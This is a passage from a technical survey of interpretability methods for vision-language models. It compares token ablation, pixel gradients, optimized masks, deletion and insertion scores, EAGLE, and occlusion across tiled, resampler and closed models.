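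Some of the information about relations may also be outside the objects' tokens. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, studied models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families with images of three objects in a row or column. A probe trained to predict the objects' order from their tokens also gave consistent answers on the background, in strips aligned with each object. Swapping only the tokens of the left and right squares between images didn't reliably change the answers, but when the background strips were swapped too, the model switched to the square on the opposite side.

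The strip swap is a large intervention. In Qwen2-VL-7B, each strip was 4 tokens wide on a 12 by 12 grid, so two strips covered two thirds of the image if they ran the full height. Still, the swap result means an attribution map for a left-or-right answer could correctly highlight empty wall above an object. Removing only the object's tokens would then understate how much the answer depends on the picture.

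Two other studies found that object tokens mattered more than random ones. *CircuitProbe* (2025) used the same mean-embedding replacement on video models, and *GeoLLaVA-8K* (2025) ran the ablation on remote-sensing images.

### Keeping only the object's tokens

Ablation tests whether the model needs an object's tokens, while Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Look at Where You Think*, tested whether those tokens are enough. They let Qwen3.5-4B encode the whole image, then deleted every visual token outside a human-drawn box around the evidence and left the rest at their original positions. The 524 questions came from V\* and TreeBench, two benchmarks of fine detail.

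The model answered 60.7% of the questions correctly from the box tokens alone, 60.1% from the full image, and 38.0% from an equal area of other tokens. This strongly supports matching tokens to image regions by their grid position, because the box tokens contained nearly all the information these questions required. But the encoder had already processed the whole image, so the box tokens could include context from outside the box.

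The average includes opposite changes on two benchmarks. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.5% on V\*, where the answer usually depends on one small object, but rose from 46.5% to 51.1% on TreeBench, whose questions relate several objects. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost 9.9 points on V\*. Surrounding tokens seem to improve accuracy on some questions and reduce it on others.

One recent result appears to conflict with this evidence. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) corrupted an image, restored one token at a time inside the vision encoder, and measured how much of the original output each restoration recovered. In CLIP, the correlation between a token's effect and its overlap with the target's bounding box was only 0.062, and it was similarly low in larger models.

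This is consistent with the ablations, because restoring one token can't reveal information that many tokens hold jointly, and the encoder is still mixing patches at that stage. The overlap measure also gives low scores to single patches on large objects. A patch entirely inside a box the size of 50 patches scores 1/50, close to the score of 0 for a patch outside it. The study is preliminary, but it gives reason to be cautious about scores for single tokens inside the encoder.

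### The missing test for resamplers

All these location-based tests use models whose visual tokens form a grid, either one token per patch or one per merged block. Most also use simple photographs with a single object of each kind. There appears to be no comparable test for the query tokens of a Q-Former or Perceiver resampler. For those tokens, Pantazopoulos and colleagues offer evidence from probes.

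The nearest result comes from *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (2024), which edited InstructBLIP's image representations to erase objects that the model's captions had invented, and cut such hallucinations by 38.5%. This shows that changing the query tokens' content can remove an object from the output. But the method targets an object by name, so it doesn't show where in the image a token's content came from.

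An object's mask can identify which grid tokens to remove, but a query token has no location, and Xu and colleagues observed that a single query in BLIP-2 can attend to different regions in different heads. An analyst could use the token-to-patch matrix to pick the queries that draw most on the object. In the three-query example from the section on resamplers, patch 2 supplies shares of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 to queries 1, 2 and 3. Removing query 2 eliminates two thirds of that patch's total share, but the other queries retain the remaining third, and 40% of what query 2 gathered came from other patches.

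The queries would be better chosen by testing which ones carry information about the object. The analyst could run the resampler on the original photograph and on a copy with the object removed by inpainting, then transplant query tokens from the copy into the original run, one or a few at a time. Queries whose replacement makes the model stop detecting the object carry that information. If the matrix gives those queries high shares over the object's patches, the composed map has causal support. If the information is spread over most of the 32 queries, no choice of a few tokens will isolate it.

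The test would need a separate mean embedding for each query, because each query starts from its own learned vector and an average over all of them may resemble none. It would also need a control question about a second object in the same photograph, as Liu and colleagues used. If the model failed to identify both objects, that would mean only that the removal had damaged its representation of the whole image.

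Ablating the patch vectors before they enter the resampler would avoid the selection problem. The analyst would replace the vectors over the object with an average patch vector and let every query recompute its output. Comparing the resulting loss with the composed map's weight on the same patches would test the map directly, as easily in InstructBLIP as in LLaVA-1.5. The test wouldn't show which query tokens hold information about the object, but a user who only wants a map of the image doesn't need to know that.

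## Gradients and masks computed directly on pixels

Ablating patch vectors avoids having to know what each query token holds. An analyst can also work directly on the image, treating the whole model as one function from pixels to an answer's score. That function includes the resizing, encoder, connector and language model, so mapping attributions onto the image requires no token-to-patch matrix. This approach takes more computation, and the analyst has to choose what replaces the pixels that a test removes.

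### Gradients at the input image

Zhang and colleagues included such a map in their cropping study. They took the log-probability *v* of the answer's most likely first word, computed its gradient at every pixel, and measured the gradient's length over the three colour channels:

$$G = \lVert \nabla_x v \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{c} \left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial x_c}\right)^2}.$$

By the chain rule, the gradient inside this norm is a sum over the visual tokens:

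$$\nabla_x v = \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial t_i}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial v}{\partial t_i}.$$

The first factor serves the same purpose as the token-to-patch matrix, but it comes from the network's actual computation. It includes mixing between patches in the encoder, mixing between queries in a resampler, and the value vectors that attention products leave out.

Gradients can be large in areas of constant colour, such as blue sky. To suppress them, Zhang and colleagues apply a 3 by 3 high-pass filter to the image, which keeps edges, and then a 3 by 3 median filter, which removes isolated specks. They keep *G* where the filtered image is above its median and set it to zero elsewhere. They then average *G* within each patch, so the map has the same 24 by 24 or 16 by 16 grid as an attention map.

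Cropping with this map raised TextVQA accuracy from 47.80% to 51.67% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 33.48% to 42.23% for InstructBLIP. These gains are about half of those from relative attention for LLaVA-1.5 and about three quarters for InstructBLIP, whose attention map has to pass through a Q-Former. Cropping with pixel gradients outperformed the best external cropping tool by 2.3 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 2.6 for InstructBLIP. On DocVQA, it raised accuracy by 1.7 points for LLaVA-1.5 and lowered it by 0.2 for InstructBLIP.

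The edge filter makes these gains hard to interpret. The filter depends only on the image, and printed text consists mostly of edges, so on TextVQA it favours the right regions whatever the model does. Zhang and colleagues varied the layers and the division into blocks, but not the filter. Cropping by the edge map alone would show how much the gradients add. The filter also removes evidence for questions about plain surfaces, such as "What colour is the wall?"

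Gradients are also limited more generally because they measure only the effect of very small changes. Suppose *a* and *b* represent two signs with the same text, and the score is the smaller of 1 and *a* + *b*. If *a* and *b* both equal 1, the gradient is zero for both signs because a slight change in either leaves the score at 1, yet hiding both would reduce it to 0.

*Generalizing from SIMPLE to HARD Visual Reasoning* (2025) uses a variant that multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, separately for each word of the model's written reasoning. On a task of reading cells along a path in a table, the maps concentrated more on the path after a change in training. This rule always gives a pixel with the value zero a score of zero, so the map depends on how preprocessing scales the pixels.

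### Optimizing a mask

A mask that hides whole regions can capture large changes, which gradients miss. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, adapted iGOS++, a method that finds such masks for image classifiers. Let *I* be the image, *Ĩ* a heavily blurred copy, and *M* a mask with values between 0 and 1. The masked image mixes the two:

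$$\Phi(M) = M \odot I + (1 - M) \odot \tilde{I}.$$

Where *M* is 1, the image stays sharp, and where it is 0, the blurred copy shows. The method searches for the mask that minimizes

$$f(\Phi(M)) - f(\Phi(1-M)) + \lambda_1 \lVert 1-M \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 e^{-\gamma t} \lVert 1-M \rVert_2 + \lambda_3\, \mathrm{BTV}(M),$$

where *f* is the score of the answer and *t* counts the steps of the search. The first term is low when blurring the chosen region destroys the answer. The second is low when that region alone, kept sharp in a blurred picture, is enough to restore it. The λ₁ term penalizes blurring a large area, and BTV, a bilateral total variation, penalizes masks that aren't smooth. The λ₂ term makes the problem easier at the start of the search and fades away, which lowers the risk of getting stuck on a poor mask. The region that mattered ends up with low values of *M*, so the heat map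 shows 1 − *M*.

Suppose the answer scores −0.1 on the original photograph and −5 on the blurred one. Blurring only a road sign gives −4, and keeping only the sign sharp gives −0.3, so the first two terms come to −4 + 0.3 = −3.7. For a mask covering the whole picture, they come to −5 + 0.1 = −4.9, so without the penalties the minimization would prefer that mask. If the penalties add 0.1 for the sign and 2 for the whole picture, the totals are −3.6 and −2.9, and the sign's mask has the lower total.

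A full-sentence answer has no single score, and most of its words depend little on the image. In "Yes, the painting was created by Leonardo da Vinci", words such as "painting" and "by" kept nearly the same probability when Xing and colleagues blurred the picture, as did the later pieces of the name. They therefore compare each token's log-probability with and without the image, keep the tokens whose difference exceeds a threshold, and define *f* as the sum of those tokens' log-probabilities. They hold the answer's text fixed, so hiding part of the image can't change the words being scored.

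The formula also excludes the first token, because it tends to determine the structure of the rest of the sentence. In a reply to a yes-or-no question, the first token is usually the answer. The explanation of "Yes, the ears are erect" is therefore computed from the words after "Yes", while Zhang and colleagues' maps explain only "Yes".

### One mask for every tile and every encoder

The search needs the gradient of *f* with respect to the mask, but in tiled models the standard preprocessing blocks it. The code usually resizes and crops the image with Pillow and NumPy, which do not record their operations for the backward pass. The gradient can therefore reach the pixels of each tile, but not the photograph or the mask.

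Xing and colleagues replaced these steps with equivalent tensor operations. For the 1500 by 1000 photograph from the section on tiles, InternVL-3.5's preprocessing could look like this in PyTorch, where `img` has the shape 1 × 3 × 1000 × 1500:

```
big = F.interpolate(img, size=(896, 1344), mode="bicubic", antialias=True)
tiles = big.reshape(3, 2, 448, 3, 448).permute(1, 3, 0, 2, 4)
tiles = tiles.reshape(6, 3, 448, 448)
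thumb = F.interpolate(img, size=(448, 448), mode="bicubic", antialias=True)
views = torch.cat([tiles, thumb])
```

If `img` is the masked image, all seven views contain the same mask, resized and cropped in exactly the same way as the photograph. The mask doesn't change the photograph's dimensions, so the grid of tiles stays the same during the search.

Resizing and cropping are both linear, which makes the gradient easy to write down. Let *S* be the resize to the tile canvas, *C*ₜ the crop for tile *t*, *S*₀ the resize to the thumbnail, and *g* the gradient at each view's pixels. Then

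$$\nabla_x f = \sum_t (C_t S)^{\top} g_t + S_0^{\top} g_0.$$

The formula adds the tile's and the thumbnail's contributions to each spot, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a rule for combining two maps. Contributions with opposite signs can still cancel.

The rewritten code should reproduce the original closely but not exactly, because Pillow rounds the resized pixels to whole numbers and PyTorch doesn't. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) reports that the processors it audited offer two image backends, Pillow and torchvision. A simple check is to run the original and rewritten code on the unmasked image and compare the answer's probability.

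The same paper constructs pairs of different images that become identical once a model has resized them. All 24 attempts succeeded on four processing pipelines with a suitable resize. No attribution method can tell such images apart, so a map drawn on a large photograph has no real detail beyond that of the resized copy. An analyst can avoid this problem by working on that copy. Ge and colleagues rebuild the resized canvas that InternVL3 receives and apply their masks there. Cutting the canvas up again reproduces the original tiles.

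The same approach applies to models with several vision encoders. Cambrian combines features from four encoders, each with its own input format, and one of them isn't a transformer. Xing and colleagues apply a single mask to the image before any encoder receives it, so they get one map and don't have to reconcile four.

### Deletion and insertion scores

Xing and colleagues compared their maps with others using two standard metrics, deletion and insertion. For deletion, they replaced the image's pixels with blurred ones, starting with those the map ranked highest, and recorded how the answer's score fell. For insertion, they started from the blurred image and restored the pixels in the same order. Each metric is the area under the curve of the answer's score, scaled so that the blurred image counts as 0 and the original as 1. A good map has low deletion and high insertion.

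Blurring the top 30% of a ranking gives the same image as restoring the bottom 70%, so reversing the ranking swaps its deletion and insertion scores. A random ranking should therefore score about the same on both, and the gap between insertion and deletion shows how far a map is from chance. The table gives results on MMVP, a set of questions about image pairs that CLIP confuses, for LLaVA-1.5 and the tiled LLaVA-OneVision.

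| Map | LLaVA-1.5: deletion | Insertion | Gap | LLaVA-OneVision: deletion | Insertion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.679 | 0.441 | −0.238 | 0.341 | 0.501 | 0.160 |
| GAE | 0.778 | 0.418 | −0.360 | 0.528 | 0.589 | 0.061 |
| Iterated integrated attributions | 0.401 | 0.805 | 0.404 | 0.576 | 0.551 | −0.025 |
| Optimized mask | 0.366 | 0.811 | 0.445 | 0.305 | 0.778 | 0.473 |

Grad-CAM weights a layer's activations by gradients, GAE is the method that R-GAE adapts, and iterated integrated attributions (IIA) repeatedly integrate gradients along internal layers. IIA nearly matches the optimized mask on LLaVA-1.5 but does no better than a random ranking on LLaVA-OneVision, where the mask works as well as it does on LLaVA-1.5. This is the best evidence that treating the model as a function of pixels helps with tiles.

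The size of the advantage is less certain. Xing and colleagues don't explain how they placed the tile tokens on the image for the methods that need a layout. A map with its tokens in the wrong order would also score near chance, so the drop may reflect a misplaced grid as well as a weakness of the method. Grad-CAM and GAE would have scored better on LLaVA-1.5 with their maps inverted, which suggests that either the methods or their adaptation suited this model badly, and makes them weak baselines.

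For Cambrian, Grad-CAM was the only method available for comparison with the mask. Grad-CAM scored 0.416 on deletion and 0.513 on insertion, while the mask scored 0.375 and 0.657.

### What the comparison favours

The mask has a built-in advantage in this test because it is optimized to lower the answer's score when the chosen region is blurred and raise it when only that region is sharp, which is nearly what deletion and insertion measure. The search and the test also use the same blurred copy and the same selected words. The other methods are not tuned this way, so the mask was likely to beat them, though this wasn't guaranteed because the search optimizes for one good region while the scores depend on the whole ranking.

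A fairer test would differ from the optimization objective. For example, an analyst could optimize with blur and score with inpainted backgrounds, or score only the first part of the curve. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* reports deletion and insertion at 10%, 20% and 30% of the image, on the grounds that large masks, unnatural images and saturation dominate the later steps.

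It also helped that Xing and colleagues kept only the questions for which blurring the image clearly changed the answer's probability in all their models. That left 35% of MMVP (about 105 questions), 47% of MMStar and 34% of CV-Bench. The filter is reasonable, because there is no region to find when the answer doesn't depend on the image, and they acknowledge that the search may fail in such cases. But questions in actual use aren't filtered, and on the full MMVP set, a quarter of LLaVA-1.5's answers lost less than 30% of their probability when the whole image was blurred.

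The maps also disagreed with human attention. On a dataset of where people look when answering questions about images, the rank correlation was about −0.2 for both LLaVA models, and the overlap was about 1%. A model needn't look where people do, but maps unrelated to human attention would have a correlation near zero. The negative correlation means the maps tended to favour regions people ignored, and Xing and colleagues don't investigate why.

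None of the models they tested uses a Q-Former or Perceiver resampler. They ran the method on the LLaVA models, Cambrian and Mini-Gemini, which adds a high-resolution encoder. Cambrian comes closest because its connector uses learned queries, but it ties each query to a region of the image. Nothing in the method would stop it from working on InstructBLIP, but so far the direct evidence that pixel-level maps work through a Q-Former is the gain Zhang and colleagues got from cropping.

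### An outside test and a rival method

*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reran the optimized mask on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-3.5 as a baseline for its method, EAGLE. It also tested LLaVA-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM. The table gives the gap between insertion and deletion scores on MMVP, for the answer tokens that changed most when the whole image was masked.

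| Model | LLaVA-CAM | Optimized mask | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | −0.008 | 0.036 | 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.013 | 0.065 | 0.223 |
| InternVL-3.5 4B | −0.032 | 0.029 | 0.235 |

In this test, the mask was barely better than a random ranking on LLaVA-1.5, where Xing and colleagues had reported a gap of 0.445. The scales differ because Chen, Guo and colleagues used raw probabilities and describe no filter on the questions, but this can't fully explain the result, since EAGLE reached 0.184 on the same questions. The settings may also matter. When Xing and colleagues raised λ₂ from 0.1 to 1, the mask's deletion score on LLaVA-1.5 worsened from 0.366 to 0.514 and its insertion score from 0.811 to 0.705. The method will probably need tuning for each new model.

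EAGLE needs no gradients. It cuts the image into up to 64 superpixels, which are small regions of similar colour, and adds them to a list one at a time. Each time, it picks the region that most increases the sum of two quantities: the answer's probability when the model sees only the listed regions, and the loss of probability when those regions are missing. With 64 regions, the search takes 2,080 inferences by the paper's count. EAGLE only compares outputs, so it works the same way with tiles or a resampler. However, none of the paper's three model families includes a resampler, and the paper doesn't state whether InternVL's tiling was on.

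This objective also resembles the deletion and insertion metrics, so EAGLE's lead in the table partly reflects what it was optimized for. A pointing test on COCO captions is better evidence. It checks whether the brightest spot of a map for an object word falls inside the object's outline. EAGLE's did 78% of the time for both LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5, compared with 56% and 52% for the optimized mask and 14% and 47% for Token Activation Map. Superpixels follow the edges of objects, which may help EAGLE here, and agreement with an outline still only tests plausibility.

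EAGLE can also identify regions that cause an error. InternVL-3.5 failed to recognize a spoon partly covered by a fork, and removing the head of the fork from the image corrected the answer. An attention map could have highlighted the fork, but it could not have shown that removing it would correct the answer.

### Cost, blur and mask resolution

Xing and colleagues report that their method takes 7.4 seconds per sample. Optimizing separate masks for deletion and insertion scored slightly better on two of three benchmarks but took 19.1 seconds, so they used a single mask. In the outside test, the method took 31 to 35 seconds on MMVP and used 20 to 93 GB of graphics memory, because the backward pass has to store the intermediate results of the whole model. EAGLE needed only 9 to 17 GB but took three to four minutes, and up to 13 minutes for captions. The simple gradient map is much faster,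 adding 2.4 seconds for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.6 for InstructBLIP when used to choose a crop.

The blurred copy determines what a mask can find. The gradient for a mask value is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial M_j} = \sum_c \left(I_{jc} - \tilde{I}_{jc}\right) \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{jc}},$$

where *c* runs over the colour channels of pixel *j*. In the middle of a clear sky, the original and blurred pixels are the same, so the gradient is zero and the penalty pushes the mask back to 1. The sky can't appear on the map, even if the question is about its colour. Blur also leaves broad shapes and colours visible. If the model can still tell from a smear that a flower is yellow, the method may conclude that the answer doesn't depend on the image.

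Other fillers, such as black or noise, make the input unusual, which can change an answer for reasons unrelated to what they hide. In Xing and colleagues' comparison on MMVP, blur scored 0.366 for deletion and 0.811 for insertion, a blank image 0.407 and 0.644, and noise 0.381 and 0.696. They don't make clear whether the scoring used the same filler as the search. If it did, the three pairs of scores measure slightly different things.

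The mask is also coarser than the pixels it covers. In a GitHub copy of the project instructions for *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, the example command sets a size of 32, which appears to be the number of cells along each side of the mask. Over LLaVA-1.5's 336-pixel input, a cell would be 10.5 pixels wide, slightly less than a patch. Over a 1500 by 1000 photograph, it would cover about 47 by 31 pixels, which is wider than InternVL-3.5's tile tokens. A coarse mask helps because a search over individual pixels could find patterns that fool the model without hiding anything meaningful. But the resulting map is no more detailed than its cells, even if the software draws it smoothly.

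### Occluders that cross a border

The simplest pixel-level test slides a small opaque square, an occluder, across the image and records how the answer's probability changes. The result at each position depends partly on how the square lines up with the patch grid. A patch-sized square covers one patch completely when the two are aligned. Shifted by half a patch in both directions, it covers a quarter of each of four patches, and the model may still be able to extract information from all four. The map can then show a regular ripple caused by the patch grid rather than the picture.

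Tile borders have a larger effect because the encoder processes each tile separately, as *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) describes. An example is the same 1500 by 1000 photograph in InternVL-3.5, with a 60 by 60 pixel black square at two positions.

| Centre of the square | Tile tokens under the square | Thumbnail tokens under the square | Tokens that can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (250, 250) | 4, in one tile | 2 | 512 of 1,792 |
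| (500, 500) | 4, in four tiles | 2 | 1,280 of 1,792 |

At (500, 500), the square sits where four tiles meet. It covers nearly all of one corner token in each tile (sequence positions 255, 496, 783 and 1024) and parts of thumbnail tokens 1653 and 1669. Each of the four tiles has a black corner, so all 256 of its tokens can change. At (250, 250), the same square affects only one tile and the thumbnail. The answer's score could drop more at the border because the square disturbs more of the input, even if neither location contains anything relevant.

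Models whose tiles overlap have a similar problem over a wider area. *Molmo and PixMo* (2024) describes crops that share a margin of four patches, or 56 pixels. A square inside the margin appears in two crops, or in four near a corner, and again in the low-resolution view of the whole image.

Drawing the occluders on the resized canvas, aligned with the token grid, removes the ripple but not the effect of the tile borders. That effect requires a control, such as placing the same square over background at a similar position near another tile border and subtracting the effect measured there. Averaging over several small shifts of the square also helps, but it blurs the map.

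*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses a related test that checks token attributions by perturbing pixels. It ranks the visual tokens, blurs the image regions that correspond to the highest-ranked ones, and re-encodes the image at each of up to 20 steps. This is closer to how the model works than blanking tokens after the encoder, because blurring a region also removes the information it contributed to other tokens. But the test also needs the grid to find each token's region, so it can't be used on a resampler without a token-to-patch matrix.

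Blurring a region chosen in advance avoids that step. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) tests this on six models, including the tiled LLaVA-NeXT. It uses a separate detector to find the object named in the question, outlines the object with a segmentation model and blurs it. When the detector finds nothing, the method blurs the whole image. This happened for fewer than 3% of samples on two benchmarks but about 19% on HallusionBench, where many questions concern charts. The procedure can show whether a model uses the object a person would expect, but not whether it relied on something else.

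### Closed models

Users of a closed model can't see its tokens, attention weights or gradients, so they can make a map only by changing the image. How much they can learn depends on what the provider returns.

If the provider returns probabilities, occlusion works directly. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams* (2025) covers part of an exam image with a black square and measures the change in the log-probability of the chosen option. A region counts as supporting the answer if hiding it lowers the probability, and as working against the answer if hiding it raises the probability. This can take many runs, since a 60-pixel square moved in steps of 30 pixels has 1,568 positions on a 1500 by 1000 photograph. *GLIMPSE* (2025) adds that perturbation methods need more computation as the answer gets longer, which makes them impractical for long free-form text.

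If the provider returns only text, the analyst has to compare answers. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) introduces PixelSHAP, which segments the image into objects, hides different combinations of them, and measures how similar each new answer is to the original by comparing text embeddings. The paper tests the method on GPT-4o and reports a runtime of less than a minute per image. An object's score estimates its Shapley value, its average effect over all combinations of the other objects. Suppose a photograph contains two dogs, and either is enough for the answer "there is a dog". Hiding one at a time wouldn't change the answer, so that test would score both zero, but the Shapley value gives each dog half the credit.

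This design has two weaknesses. If hiding an object changes "left" to "right" in a long sentence, the embeddings of the two sentences may still be very similar, so a decisive object could get a low score. The segmentation also determines which regions can be scored. The experiments on spatial relations found usable information in strips of background above and below the objects, which a method that only hides segmented objects would miss.

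Closed models may also split images into tiles without users knowing where the borders are. An analyst can still check an unexpected hot spot with the padding test from the section on tiles, which only requires changing the image.
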